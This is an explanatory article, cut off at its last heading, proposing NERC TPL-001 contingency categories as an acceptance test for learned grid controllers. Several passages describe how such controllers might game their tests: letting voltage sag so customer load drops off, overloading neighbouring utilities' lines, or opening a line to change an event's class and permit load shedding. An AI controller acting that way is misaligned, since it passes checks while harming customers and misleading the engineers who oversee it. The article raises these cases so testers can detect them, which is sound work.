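# NERC transmission planning contingency categories as a test suite for learned grid controllers

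## Planning contingencies, TPL-001 and learned grid controllers

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power plants to the areas where people use it. Its equipment sometimes fails, such as when lightning hits a line, a transformer burns out, or a generator shuts itself down. A contingency is the unexpected loss of one or more pieces of grid equipment, and contingency analysis simulates such losses in advance to see whether the rest of the grid would keep working. In the United States and parts of Canada, planners do this under TPL-001, a mandatory standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Table 1 of the standard lists planning events, in categories P0 to P7, for which the grid must meet stated performance requirements. It also lists rarer and more severe extreme events, which planners must study but for which the standard sets no required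 level of performance.

Researchers have been training machine-learning programs to run grids. These learned controllers are control policies, trained on data or simulation, that map observed grid states to actions such as opening a line or moving generation from one plant to another. A utility needs an acceptance test before it lets such a program control real equipment, and Table 1 is an obvious candidate.

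### How a grid fails

No one can direct power to a particular customer. Electricity spreads over every available path according to the physics of the network, and when a line drops out, its flow immediately shifts to the remaining lines. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025), a survey of learned grid control, describes how outages can then spread. A line loaded above its thermal limit heats up and sags toward the ground, and nearby equipment can be damaged. Operators or automatic devices therefore disconnect the line rather than let it burn, which pushes its flow onto yet other lines.

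Planners express the limit as a Facility Rating. The normal rating applies continuously, while an emergency rating applies only for a stated time. The line loading ratio, rho, is the flow on a line divided by its limit. A line is overloaded when rho exceeds 1.

In an invented example, three identical lines carry 600 MW from a group of power plants to a city. Each has a normal rating of 280 MW and an emergency rating of 320 MW for half an hour. With all three in service, each carries 200 MW, and rho is 200/280, or 0.71. If one line fails, the other two carry 300 MW each, which is a rho of 1.07 against the normal rating and 0.94 against the emergency rating. Readers of a controller's test report therefore need to know which rating was used to calculate rho, since the same 300 MW is an overload under one and acceptable under the other. The city will keep its power if somebody reduces the transfer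 to 560 MW within the half hour, for instance by redispatch, which means lowering output at the distant plants and raising it at plants near the city. If nobody acts and a second line trips, the last one faces 600 MW, a rho of 2.14, and it will trip too. Engineers call this cascading, the uncontrolled successive loss of grid elements triggered by an incident.

Voltage problems can lead to the same result. Heavily loaded lines absorb reactive power, the component of alternating-current power that holds voltage up, so the lines that take over a lost line's flow tend to lower the voltage around them. Much of the load then draws more current to get the same power, which loads the lines further, and past a certain point the voltage collapses. For example, *August 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026) lists a June 2026 technical presentation to a NERC subcommittee on the separation and blackout of eastern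 Wyoming and western South Dakota, and gives voltage collapse as the cause. Short circuits can act faster, throwing generators out of step with the rest of the grid within a second or two.

### Counting losses

Planners write N for the full set of elements in service. A grid meets N-1 if it stays within limits after losing any single element. At 560 MW, the three lines meet it with no margin, because any two of them can carry 280 MW each indefinitely. At 600 MW, they meet it only by relying on the emergency rating and a prompt redispatch.

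N-1-1 is the loss of one element followed by the loss of another, with time between them for operators to prepare for the second loss through system adjustments such as redispatch and switching. In the example, after losing one line, operators would reduce the transfer from 600 to 320 MW. If a second line then failed, the last line could carry the full 320 MW for half an hour while operators cut the flow further. N-k is the loss of k elements together, or in sequence without adjustments between the losses. If a storm took down two of the three lines at once during a 560 MW transfer, the remaining line would have a rho of 2, and operators would have had no time to prepare.

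Planners need a list of contingencies because the number of possible N-k outages grows too quickly with k for anyone to simulate them all. A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 possible single losses, 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible triples. Table 1 narrows the set by physical cause, such as a circuit breaker that sticks while clearing a fault, or two circuits that hang from the same towers.

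Every simulation starts from a base case, which models the grid at one load level, with one dispatch (which plants run and at what output) and one topology (how the switches connect the equipment). The results may not hold for a different base case. The same three lines that pass at 560 MW on a mild night fail at 700 MW on a hot afternoon, because losing one then puts 350 MW on each of the other two, above even the emergency rating.

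### What TPL-001 requires, and of whom

NERC is a private corporation that develops and enforces mandatory reliability standards. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission in the United States, certified it for this role in 2006, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The version of TPL-001 in force is TPL-001-5.1, NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*. It applies to Transmission Planners, which plan the grid in their own areas and are often part of a utility, and to Planning Coordinators, which bring together the plans for a wider region.

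Both must keep a simulation model of their area that includes existing equipment, planned additions, load forecasts, firm commitments to carry power, and the resources that will serve the load. They use it to prepare a Planning Assessment every year. For the nearer years, the steady-state part covers peak load in year one or two and in year five, plus off-peak load in one of the five years. Another study covers peak load in a later year. Planners must also rerun the near-term cases with changed assumptions, such as a higher load forecast or different plant retirements. Separate analyses cover short circuits and stability, meaning whether generators stay in step and voltages recover after a fault. Planners can use an older study instead of a new one if the system has not materially changed and the study is either no more than five years old or they can justify relying on it despite its age.

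If the grid fails to meet the performance requirements in a simulated planning event, the planner must write a Corrective Action Plan showing how the grid will meet them. NERC's examples of remedies include new lines, operating procedures, automatic generator tripping, and a Remedial Action Scheme (RAS), which automatically detects predetermined conditions and takes corrective action. If a simulated extreme event ends in cascading, the planner only has to evaluate possible ways to make the event less likely or less harmful.

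TPL-001-5.1 concerns the grid that planners intend to have some years from now. NERC gives its purpose as a system "that will operate reliably over a broad spectrum of System conditions". A failed simulation is a normal result, and planners respond with a plan to correct the problem. A planner violates the standard by skipping the studies or omitting the plan. The standard has no provision for rejecting or certifying a device. Planners must simulate the expected operation of automatic devices, such as tap-changing transformers and power flow controllers, wherever it affects the study area, but they treat these devices as part of the grid and their behavior as known. The standard contains nothing about controllers that learned their behavior, and its drafters did not write it to judge controllers of any kind.

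TPL-001 is still being revised. TPL-001-5.1 took effect on July 1, 2023, and Coyne (2026), in *Standards Update*, lists July 1, 2029 as the date it becomes fully enforceable, after a phase-in of corrective plans for category P5 (a fault combined with the failure of a protection component that has no backup). FERC's Order No. 901 addresses the risks from inverter-based resources, chiefly solar, wind and battery plants that connect through power electronics, and NERC's *Project 2025-04 Order No. 901 Planning Studies* gives November 4, 2026 as the deadline for filing a new or revised standard. The successor, TPL-001-6, passed its final ballot in July 2026, and in August Henry described it as headed to NERC's board. Slides from WECC (2025), which oversees reliability in the western grid, list changes under consideration that concern the modeling of inverter-based plants, the stress conditions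 in the studies, and the ability of those plants to stay connected through a disturbance. Anyone who builds a test on the table should check which version is in force.

### Learned controllers and how they act

Most of these controllers are trained by reinforcement learning. A program, the agent, operates a simulated grid over many episodes, receives a numerical reward at each step, and adjusts itself to collect more. Training searches for the policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because the expected value is an average, a rare failure has little effect on it unless the trainer makes failures frequent or the penalties severe. A planner, however, has to show that the grid withstands each event separately.

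In operation, the agent observes the grid (flows, generation, load and switch positions), chooses an action, and observes again after the grid responds. The speed of this loop depends on the job, and learned controllers fall roughly into three kinds.

Topology and redispatch agents act every few minutes to relieve overloaded lines. They open or close lines, or split a substation so that it behaves as two nodes, which reroutes power at almost no cost. Some can also redispatch generators, which costs money. Much of this work grew out of Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE launched in 2019. Its simulator, Grid2Op, advances in five-minute steps and by default lets the agent alter one substation and one line per step. NERC allows planned adjustments after an event only if operators can carry them out within the time that the Facility Ratings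 permit, so with a half-hour emergency rating an agent of this type gets about six moves. The simulator also automatically controls voltage and balances generation with load, as van der Sar and colleagues note, so an agent trained there has never had to manage voltage, although Table 1 includes voltage limits.

Voltage controllers adjust things like generator voltage settings, transformer taps and capacitor banks. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes one that learned to correct voltages on a standard test grid with 14 buses (the connection points in a grid model). Some of its trials included the random loss of one of four lines.

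After a short circuit, emergency controllers have seconds to act. They may disconnect some customers or trip a generator to keep the rest of the grid from losing voltage or falling out of step. Testing them requires a simulation that resolves fractions of a second, so a model with five-minute steps is too coarse.

Topology agents do nothing most of the time. An entrant in the 2019 competition introduced a warning flag based on line loading, and according to van der Sar and colleagues, all later competition solutions used some such activation threshold. The agent leaves the grid alone while the loading (rho) of every line stays below the threshold. When a line exceeds it, the neural network proposes actions, and in many designs the program simulates several of them and picks the best. Agents often include hand-written rules too, for example to reconnect any line that has dropped out. A tester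 therefore has to test the network, threshold, simulator and rules together.

The threshold applies to the grid as it is now, while N-1 concerns the grid after the next loss. If the three lines together carry 700 MW, each carries 233 MW and rho is 0.83. An agent with a threshold of 0.9 does nothing, even though the loss of any line would overload the other two beyond their emergency rating. Van der Sar and colleagues similarly note that the competition rules as a whole match an N-0 setting, in which nobody anticipates a contingency, while real operators work to N-1. Later competitions added an opponent that attacks lines, which pushes agents toward safer behavior without imposing the N-1 condition.

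### The list as an acceptance test

The proposal is to run the events of Table 1 on a grid model with the learned controller in the loop, and to accept the controller only if the grid still meets the table's requirements. The list is public, and the industry approved it by ballot. Its entries reflect how equipment actually fails, so a developer cannot pick easy outages. Planners already have the models and software, and their engineers know how to read the results. Research benchmarks lack most of these advantages. The voltage controller above was tested on four outages on a small grid, chosen by whoever designed the experiment.

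No NERC rule seems to require testing a learned grid controller against all of Table 1 in TPL-001, and no published study seems to have done so. The evidence for the second claim is thin. A utility may have run the full test without publishing the results, or researchers may have covered most of the categories under other names. Published studies do test learned controllers on parts of the table, mostly single line outages.

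Engineering details partly determine whether a controller can be tested against the list. A planning study usually uses snapshots of a future year, while an agent may require a history of five-minute observations. Some categories involve a fault that protection clears in a fraction of a second, long before a topology agent's next observation. N-1-1 events leave time for adjustments, so the agent can act.

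Passing every event does not show that a learned controller helped, because a properly planned grid already meets the requirements for P0 to P7 without one. An agent that never acts, either by design or because its threshold for acting is never reached, would pass every event on such a grid. To tell whether the controller helped, testers must run the same events again with the controller taking no action, which is the do-nothing baseline. The comparison can also show that the controller made things worse, because an agent that opened a line to relieve a mild overload may have removed the path that the grid needed when the next line failed.

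## What each contingency category demands

Anyone scoring a learned controller has to know which category each simulated event belongs to and what planners may give up in that category. If a grid loses one transmission line and the controller disconnects 40 MW of customers to keep everything else within limits, that is normally a failure under Table 1 of TPL-001-5.1. The same response could be acceptable if the grid had lost two lines an hour apart.

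### Reading the table

A fault is a short circuit. In a single line-to-ground fault, one of a circuit's three conductors touches the ground. In a three-phase fault, all three short together, which is rarer and usually harder on the grid. Relays detect the fault and open circuit breakers, the heavy switches at each end of the equipment. The relays and their wiring, communications and power supply make up the protection system. When it works as designed, the breakers usually open within about a tenth of a second, which engineers call normal clearing. If part of it fails, backup equipment clears the fault later and often disconnects more of the grid.

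A bus is the conductor inside a substation where lines, transformers and generators connect, and a bus-tie breaker joins two buses. A shunt device, such as a capacitor bank, is connected between the grid and the ground and raises or lowers the voltage. A direct-current (DC) line typically has two poles, one positive and one negative, and can often carry power on either one alone. Extra-high-voltage (EHV) facilities operate above 300 kV, and high-voltage (HV) facilities operate at 300 kV or below.

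Two columns of the table cover service to customers. Firm Transmission Service is transmission capacity sold with the highest priority, for example to a city utility that buys power from a distant plant. Non-Consequential Load Loss includes load that operators or automatic devices deliberately shed to relieve the grid. It excludes Consequential Load Loss, which occurs when protection removes the equipment serving customers to clear a fault, as when lightning hits the only line into a small town. Planners may accept Consequential Load Loss in every category except P0, so it has no column. If a controller opens a healthy line to relieve an overload and a town loses power as a result, the loss is Non-Consequential because the line was not opened to clear a fault.

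The table below condenses the planning events in NERC's Table 1. "Fn 9" and "fn 12" mark limited exceptions in the standard's footnotes.

| Category | Initial condition | Event | Fault type | Voltage class | May planners interrupt firm service? | May they accept Non-Consequential Load Loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Normal | None | None | EHV and HV | No | No |
| P1 | Normal | Loss of one generator, circuit, transformer, shunt device or DC pole | Three-phase (single line-to-ground for a DC pole) | EHV and HV | No (fn 9) | No (fn 12) |
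| P2, line opening | Normal | One end of a line section opens | None | EHV and HV | No (fn 9) | No (fn 12) |
| P2, bus or breaker fault | Normal | Fault on a bus section, or inside a breaker other than a bus-tie breaker | Single line-to-ground | Split | EHV no (fn 9), HV yes | EHV no, HV yes |
| P2, bus-tie fault | Normal | Fault inside a bus-tie breaker | Single line-to-ground | EHV and HV | Yes | Yes |
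| P3 | One generator lost, then system adjustments | Loss of one more element of any type in P1 | As in P1 | EHV and HV | No (fn 9) | No (fn 12) |
| P4, stuck breaker | Normal | Fault on a generator, circuit, transformer, shunt device or bus section, and a breaker other than a bus-tie breaker sticks | Single line-to-ground | Split | EHV no (fn 9), HV yes | EHV no, HV yes |
| P4, stuck bus-tie | Normal | Fault on a bus, and the bus-tie breaker sticks | Single line-to-ground | EHV and HV | Yes | Yes |
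| P5 | Normal | Fault on a generator, circuit, transformer, shunt device or bus section, and a protection component without a backup fails | Single line-to-ground | Split | EHV no (fn 9), HV yes | EHV no, HV yes |
| P6 | One circuit, transformer, shunt device or DC pole lost, then system adjustments | Loss of another circuit, transformer, shunt device or DC pole | Three-phase (single line-to-ground for a DC pole) | EHV and HV | Yes | Yes |
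| P7 | Normal | Loss of two adjacent circuits on the same towers, or of both poles of a DC line | Single line-to-ground | EHV and HV | Yes | Yes |

The fault types matter only in stability simulations, because a steady-state study models the grid after it has settled, when the only remaining effect of the fault is the missing equipment. If the grid meets the criteria in a stability simulation with a three-phase fault, planners do not have to repeat the simulation with a single line-to-ground fault.

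### Requirements for every planning event

The grid must remain stable in every planning event, without cascading or uncontrolled islanding (an unplanned split into separate areas). Flows must stay within the applicable Facility Ratings, and voltages and their changes from pre-event values must stay within acceptable limits. In stability studies, voltage must also recover acceptably during the first seconds after the event. P0 has only the steady-state requirements because it includes no disturbance that could affect stability.

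NERC lets planners set their own voltage limits. For the seconds after a fault, planners must specify at least a low-voltage level and the longest time that the voltage may stay below it. They also write their own criteria for identifying cascading, voltage instability and uncontrolled islanding. A controller's result therefore depends partly on where it is tested. If one planner accepts 92 percent of nominal voltage after a contingency and its neighbor requires 95 percent, a controller that leaves a bus at 93 percent passes only under the first planner's limits. Developers who train on a public benchmark have to get these limits from the utility because the standard does not list them.

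Planners have to simulate the loss of the failed element and of everything that protection and other automatic controls would disconnect as a result. This includes generators that would trip because their voltage has dropped too far, and lines loaded beyond the point at which their relays operate. A simulator without these steps might report a heavily loaded line where the real grid would have disconnected it.

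When the voltage sags, some motors and electronic equipment at customers' sites switch off by themselves, reducing the load on the grid. Under a note to Table 1, planners may not rely on this relief to meet the steady-state requirements. A learned voltage controller might well exploit it, because in a simulator where load disconnects at low voltage, letting the voltage sag is an easy way to clear an overload. Testers should therefore check how much load remains connected at the end of each run, as well as the flows.

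The note that allows planned adjustments after an event gives "Transmission configuration changes and re-dispatch of generation" as examples. Topology and redispatch agents take these same actions, so Table 1 does not rule them out. But it is unclear whether an action counts as planned if a neural network selects it when the event occurs. An operating procedure, by contrast, specifies in advance who will do what. A tester could make the controller more like an operating procedure by logging its action in every simulated event, so that planners and operators can review the actions beforehand.

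### Stability rules that differ by category

Synchronous generators on the same grid turn in step. During a nearby fault, a generator cannot deliver its full output, so the excess power from the turbine speeds up the rotor. If the fault lasts too long, the generator slips out of step, or loses synchronism.

In P1, no generating unit may lose synchronism. A generator does not count as having lost synchronism if protection disconnects it to clear the fault or a Remedial Action Scheme trips it. If a learned emergency controller deliberately trips a generator, this exemption would presumably apply only if the controller qualifies as a Remedial Action Scheme.

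In P2 to P7, a generator may lose synchronism as long as the resulting swings do not trip any transmission equipment other than the unit and its directly connected facilities. Many transmission line relays use the ratio of voltage to current to estimate the distance to a fault. When a generator slips out of step, this ratio swings on nearby lines and can move far enough that relays open several healthy lines as if they had faults.

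If a three-phase fault hits one of a power plant's two outgoing lines and the breakers clear it normally, the event is P1 and the plant must stay in synchronism. If a single line-to-ground fault hits the same line and a breaker sticks, the event is P4, and the plant is allowed to lose synchronism and trip as long as the surrounding lines stay in service.

In categories P1 through P7, power oscillations must die down at an acceptable rate. Planners set that rate, as they do the voltage limits.

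### One failure: P0, P1 and P2

P0 is the grid with everything in service. A line that is overloaded under the forecast summer afternoon load, before anything has failed, is a P0 violation. On a properly planned grid, a controller has nothing to fix in P0, but it can create a violation by opening a line and overloading its neighbor. Testers therefore have to run P0 with the controller switched on, even though no equipment fails.

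P1 is the loss of a single element, as when lightning strikes one of three lines into a city and the line stays out of service. Flows and voltages must return to within limits, and except in the narrow circumstances of footnote 12, operators may not cut customers' power to relieve the grid. P1 also covers the loss of a generator, a transformer, a capacitor bank, or one pole of a DC line. Most published tests include only line outages, so they cover only part of P1.

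P2 also starts with a single failure, but that failure can remove several elements at once. When an insulator fails on a bus in a 138 kV substation, for instance, relays open every breaker on that bus, disconnecting all the lines connected to it. A breaker can also short-circuit internally. Protection then has to clear the fault from both sides of the breaker, which disconnects whatever is on either side. If the bus-tie breaker fails, the substation may lose both buses.

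In the mildest P2 event, a breaker opens at one end of a line section without a fault, perhaps by mistake. Customers along the line then get power only from the other end, and the voltage may sag toward the open end.

Topology agents complicate P2 because they change which lines connect to which bus. Suppose four lines share a bus and an agent moves two of them to a second bus to relieve an overload. A fault on the original bus now removes two lines instead of four, and a fault on the second bus removes two more lines than before. A tester who works out the consequences of each bus fault only once, from the original layout, will simulate the wrong events once the agent acts. The same applies to stuck breakers in P4.

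### Two failures with time in between: P3 and P6

P3 starts with the loss of a generator, after which operators adjust the system and then a second element fails. For example, a gas plant near a city breaks down in the morning, operators start reserve units and change the dispatch, and in the afternoon a transmission line trips. Planners may not plan to shed load for P3, except as footnote 12 allows.

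P6 begins with the loss of a circuit, transformer, shunt device or DC pole. For example, a large transformer fails, and replacing it can take a year or more. Operators redispatch generation around it, and weeks later a line in the same area trips. Under P6, planners may rely on load shedding after the second loss.

The requirement is probably stricter in P3 because generators are out of service much more often than lines or transformers. If planners could shed load whenever one generator was down and something else failed, they would shed it fairly often.

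The "yes" in the P6 row allows Non-Consequential Load Loss only after the second loss. Footnote 9 governs the adjustments made between the two losses, and it requires that redispatch cause no Non-Consequential Load Loss. A controller that disconnects customers after the first line fails, to prepare for a possible second failure, has therefore shed load for a single contingency. Testers who check only the final state of a P6 run would miss this, so they should score the grid after each loss.

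Table 1 also omits one order of events. P3 covers a generator loss followed by a line loss, but neither P3 nor P6 covers the reverse. The order matters little in an ordinary study, because the same two elements are out at the end. A learned controller, however, chooses its adjustments after seeing the first loss, and a generator outage looks quite different from a line outage, so the two orders test different decisions. Running both takes little extra work, though only the generator-first order is a planning event.

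### One fault with several consequences: P4, P5 and P7

In P4, a breaker sticks when it should open to clear a fault. For example, if lightning hits a 230 kV line and the breaker at one end fails to open, the fault keeps drawing current until backup relays open the neighboring breakers, which may take another line or a transformer out of service. Planners assume that all three phases stay closed if one mechanism moves them together, and that only one stays closed if the breaker can move each phase separately.

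In P5 the breaker works but the protection system fails. NERC limits the category to components without a backup, such as a single relay with no comparable alternative, a single battery supply in the substation, or a single control circuit to the breaker. Communications systems and battery supplies are exempt if a control center monitors them, since someone would notice a failure and could repair it before a fault occurred. If the only relay at one end of a line fails unnoticed and lightning then strikes the line, the breaker at that end stays closed. Relays at the far ends of the other lines into the substation eventually open their own breakers, and the whole substation may lose power.

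P5 problems are usually fixed in the substation. The grid operator PJM (2025) recommended about $2.4 million of equipment upgrades at several substations to fix P5 violations, a small sum for transmission work. A learned controller is unlikely to replace such upgrades because a topology agent would act too late and a second relay is cheap.

The phase-in of corrective plans for P5 runs until 2029, so a utility can comply with the standard while its grid still fails some P5 events. A controller should not be penalized for a P5 event that the grid also fails under the do-nothing baseline.

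P7 is the loss of two circuits that hang next to each other on the same towers, for example when a tornado brings down a tower. It also covers the loss of both poles of a DC line, while the loss of one pole is P1. Circuits that share towers for a mile or less are excluded. In P4, P5 and P7, the losses happen simultaneously or nearly so, and operators have no time to prepare. A slow controller can affect the outcome only through the state in which it left the grid before the fault or through its actions afterward.

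### Who may lose power

Table 1 is stricter for more likely failures and for faults on the EHV grid, where a problem can spread further. Planners may not rely on load shedding in P1, in P3 or for the line opening in P2, except under footnote 12. They may rely on it at any voltage in P6 and P7, and for faults involving a bus-tie breaker. For the other bus and breaker faults in P2, the other stuck breakers in P4 and all of P5, they may rely on it for HV but not for EHV. Footnote 12 does not apply to these EHV events, so the prohibition is stricter than in P1.

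Events often remove equipment at several voltages. The lowest of these voltages determines the event's class, and most transformers count at their low-side voltage. Suppose a breaker sticks in a 345 kV substation and backup protection disconnects two 345 kV lines. The event is EHV, and planners may not shed load. If the same stuck breaker also takes out a 345/138 kV transformer, the event becomes HV and planners may shed load, so an event that removes more equipment can have a looser requirement.

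A test program therefore has to assign the class from the list of elements that each event removes, and it should do so before the controller acts. Otherwise, a controller could gain permission to shed load by opening a 138 kV line after the fault to change the class. The footnote refers to elements removed for the event under analysis, which seems to exclude lines that the controller opens in response.

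Where Table 1 allows load shedding, it sets no limit on the amount. A controller that sheds 500 MW in a P7 event meets the table's requirements even if 50 MW would have been enough. Testers learn little from a pass on these rows, so they should compare the amount shed with the do-nothing baseline and with what a human operator would shed.

### Footnote 9: interrupting firm service by redispatch

In rows marked with footnote 9, planners may curtail Firm Transmission Service only by redispatching generators that are obligated to redispatch. Facilities inside and outside the planner's region must stay within their ratings, and the redispatch must not cause any Non-Consequential Load Loss. If few generators are available for redispatch, planners should also study cases in which some of them are unavailable.

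A valid test must limit a redispatch agent to generators with an obligation to redispatch. An agent that can move every generator in the simulator will solve some overloads by turning up plants whose owners never agreed to help. The test also needs a grid model that extends beyond the agent's own territory so that it can check ratings there. An agent that models only its home grid can solve its own problem by overloading a neighbor's lines.

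Some customers buy conditional firm service, which the provider may curtail under stated conditions. Planners may also curtail this service in studies of the conditions on which the sale was based.

### Footnote 12: load shedding after a single failure

Footnote 12 lets planners rely on a limited amount of load shedding in P1, P3 and the line-opening event of P2. It came out of a dispute between NERC and its regulator, FERC, which in April 2012 sent back NERC's proposed standards and directed it to revise an earlier footnote on load shedding. NERC's board adopted new versions in February 2013, and FERC approved TPL-001-4 that October. FERC's *Transmission Planning Reliability Standards*, its rulemaking text on that version, describes the provision as a blend of quantitative and qualitative parameters with a firm limit on the amount of load shed.

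The limit on planned load shedding is 75 MW for US entities. Elsewhere, the amount should follow the relevant government's policy. Even below the limit, planners who want to rely on load shedding within the near-term planning horizon first have to put the proposal through an open stakeholder process, with advance notice, public meetings, written answers to questions and a way to resolve disputes. They must tell participants where they would shed load, how many customers of each type would be affected, how often and for how long they expect it to happen, how it would affect the community's health and safety, and which alternatives they rejected.

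Load shedding in the plan for year one also requires regulatory review if it amounts to 25 MW or more or responds to a contingency above 300 kV. The planner must ensure that the authorities responsible for retail electric service do not object. NERC then determines whether the proposal would harm the reliability of the wider grid.

A learned controller fits badly into this procedure because the planner has to announce the location and amount of load shedding in advance, while a trained policy may choose different customers each time, depending on the state of the grid. A controller that sheds 40 MW in a P1 event does not pass just by staying under 75 MW. It could pass only if that particular load shedding had already gone through the process. Testers can count any Non-Consequential Load Loss in these rows as a failure unless the utility supplies a list of approved locations and amounts. If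 the utility does supply a list, they can prevent the controller from shedding load anywhere else.

The standard relaxes the requirements in two more situations. If circumstances beyond the planner's control delay a corrective project, such as a new line, the planner may use load shedding and curtailments that Table 1 normally forbids, as long as it documents the problem and is working to resolve it. Planners also do not have to write a corrective plan for a failure that appears in only one sensitivity case, which is a rerun of the study with a changed assumption. A utility's existing study may therefore contain failures that the utility is not obliged to fix, so testers should check for them before blaming the controller.

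### Extreme events

NERC lists extreme events separately for steady-state and stability studies. The steady-state list starts with two single losses in a row, with no system adjustments between them. It then covers local events, such as the loss of a tower line with three or more circuits, all lines in a shared corridor, an entire substation, or all units at a power plant. Wide-area events include the loss of two power plants from causes such as a failed gas pipeline, a wildfire, a hurricane or a successful cyberattack.

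Many of the extreme stability events are harsher versions of planning events. P4 and P5 use single line-to-ground faults, and the extreme list repeats them with three-phase faults. For example, a single line-to-ground fault on a transmission line with a stuck breaker is P4, while a three-phase fault with the same stuck breaker is an extreme event. Testers can therefore raise the difficulty in steps by keeping the location and the failed breaker the same and changing only the fault type.

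Planners must list the extreme events that they expect to be most severe, explain their selection and simulate the events. If the simulation shows cascading, they have to evaluate remedies but not carry them out. FERC proposed requiring corrective plans where planning studies showed potential cascading from a protection failure combined with a three-phase fault, but decided against it in its 2020 rule on TPL-001-5.

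NERC ranks failing to study extreme events in the steady state as a moderate violation, the same as omitting one category from P2 to P7. Omitting P0 or P1 is a severe violation. A bad result in an extreme event is not a violation, so a controller cannot fail one under TPL-001. Scoring these events therefore requires a separate measure, such as the amount of load lost compared with the baseline.

### The same two lines in different categories

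The categories depend on the cause and timing of an outage as well as the equipment lost, so losing the same two lines can fall under several of them. Suppose three lines run into a city, and two of them, A and B, are 230 kV.

When a grid loses two transmission lines, A and B, the contingency category depends on the timing and cause of the losses. If A fails at noon, operators redispatch generation, and B fails at two o'clock, the event is P6. The grid has to stay stable and within its limits, and operators may shed load after the second loss to keep it there. If B fails three minutes after A, before anyone has made an adjustment, the event is extreme and the grid has no performance requirements to meet. If A and B run side by side on the same towers for ten miles and a storm takes down both, the event is P7, which does have performance requirements. If a breaker sticks during a fault on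 A and the backup relays disconnect B, the event is P4.

In a steady-state simulation, the P7, P4 and extreme versions look identical because the same two lines are missing and the dispatch is unchanged. If the third line overloads by more than adjustments could correct in time, the grid has failed a planning event in the P7 and P4 versions, but the overload is only a finding in the extreme version. To score the result, software that stores a contingency as a set of missing elements therefore needs to store its cause too.

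A fast controller blurs the line between P6 and the extreme event. Table 1 requires system adjustments between the two losses in P6 but sets no minimum time between them. Human operators might need twenty minutes to redispatch, while an agent that acts every five minutes might have changed the topology before the second loss. Counting that change as a system adjustment would make the event P6 and give the controller a harder test than the operators faced. However, one switching action is arguably far from the full set of adjustments that planners assume in P6. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by fixing the intervals between losses in advance and running several, including zero.

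### The current version and TPL-001-6

TPL-001-5.1 descends from four older standards that NERC merged in 2011. Papers from before the merger took effect use contingency categories A to D, which correspond roughly to no contingency, single contingencies, multiple contingencies and extreme events. These do not match P0 to P7 exactly, so a claim that a controller handled "category C" outages does not show which rows of the current table the controller covers.

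NERC (2025) began work on the successor, TPL-001-6, by asking the drafters to make sure that planning studies adequately capture how inverter-based plants affect reliability. The first ballot closed on May 4, 2026 with 82 percent approval, according to the New York State Reliability Council's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2026). The final ballot in July reached 87.51 percent, according to Texas RE's *NERC Standards Review Forum (NSRF) Public Meeting Agenda* (2026). Texas RE, which oversees compliance with NERC standards in most of Texas, expected the standard to go to NERC's board in October and then to regulators. It remains unconfirmed whether the board adopted it, whether NERC met the November 4 filing deadline, and whether the new version changes any entry in Table 1. A filing alone would not replace TPL-001-5.1 in the United States, where NERC can enforce a standard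 only after FERC approves it.

The revision could make the test harder even if every row stays the same. Inverter-based plants sometimes disconnect themselves when a nearby fault disturbs the voltage. If planners have to model this in more detail, a P1 fault that used to remove one line might also temporarily remove several hundred megawatts of solar power, and the controller would have to handle both losses. A result under TPL-001-5.1 would then be weak evidence of how the controller would perform in the new studies, and the utility would have to rerun the tests with the updated plant models.

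## Placing the controller in the study and adding its own failures

A planning study already includes many automatic devices, so planners can add a learned controller without changing the rules. But Table 1 lists failures of lines, breakers and relays, and no failures of the controller itself. The closest category is P5, in which a protection component without a backup fails. A tester therefore has to decide where the controller belongs in the simulation and then add its possible failures.

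### How controls enter a study

NERC's TPL-001-5.1 requires studies to simulate automatic devices as they are expected to act, under Requirement R3 Part 3.3 for steady-state studies and R4 Part 4.3 for stability studies. Both parts cover what happens "without operator intervention".

A planner can tell from a capacitor bank's settings at what voltage it will switch. A learned policy has no equivalent settings, because its response depends on everything it observes. To find its expected operation, the tester has to run the simulation with the complete software that the utility would install. Some policies choose among actions at random, with learned probabilities. The tester can make such a policy always take its most probable action, provided that the utility does the same in service.

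Note e to Table 1 covers slower responses by allowing planned adjustments that can be made within the time the ratings permit. R2 Part 2.7.1 lets a Corrective Action Plan rely on a RAS or an operating procedure, if the planner states how long the procedure will be needed. NERC's examples of remedies also include "new technologies", which is probably broad enough to cover a learned controller. Planners must check in each later annual assessment that the plan is still valid.

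Which clause applies depends on whether the controller advises an operator, acts on its own after a loss, or changes the grid before anything fails.

### Advice to an operator

An adviser falls under note e, because the operator makes the adjustment. The test has to include the operator's time and mistakes.

In the three-line example at 600 MW, when one line fails, the other two carry 300 MW each, 20 MW above their normal rating. Operators then have 30 minutes to shift 40 MW of generation from the distant plants to a plant in the city. If the city plant can raise its output by 4 MW a minute, the shift takes 10 minutes, so operators must give the order by minute 20.

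Suppose the controller recommends the right redispatch at minute 5. The operator spends 8 minutes checking it and accepts at minute 13, and the lines are back within their normal rating at minute 23. If the operator instead refuses at minute 13 and needs another 8 minutes to work out an alternative, the order goes out at minute 21 and the redispatch finishes at minute 31, one minute after the emergency rating expires. The event fails P1 even if the operator's alternative was better. Operators would have to refuse by minute 12, and the utility can write that deadline into its procedure.

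Refusals may be common at first. ERCOT, which operates the grid for about 90 percent of Texas load, reports in its 2025 review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that power system experts hesitate to trust recommendations they cannot trace, and that few of its staff are ready to develop and use machine-learning tools.

Operators can also accept bad advice. In the simulation, the tester can force a harmful recommendation, such as opening one of the two remaining lines, and assume that the operator accepts it. This shows how much damage one mistake could do. To learn how often operators would accept bad advice, the utility has to test them in a training simulator, mixing wrong recommendations with right ones. These trials have to be large, because even if operators reject all of 60 wrong recommendations, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 5 percent, at 95 percent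 confidence.

Operators cannot review advice that a controller fails to give. *Artificial Intelligence*, a slide presentation for Texas RE (Dziho, 2026), gives a small teaching example of a model that flags buses at risk of voltage problems. Of 45 buses, 21 were at risk. The model flagged 16 of these, missed the other 5, and wrongly flagged 2 more. An operator who checked every flag could have caught the two false alarms but would have had no reason to look at the five missed buses. Dziho lists the absence of contingency scenarios among the example's limitations.

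### Automatic action after a loss

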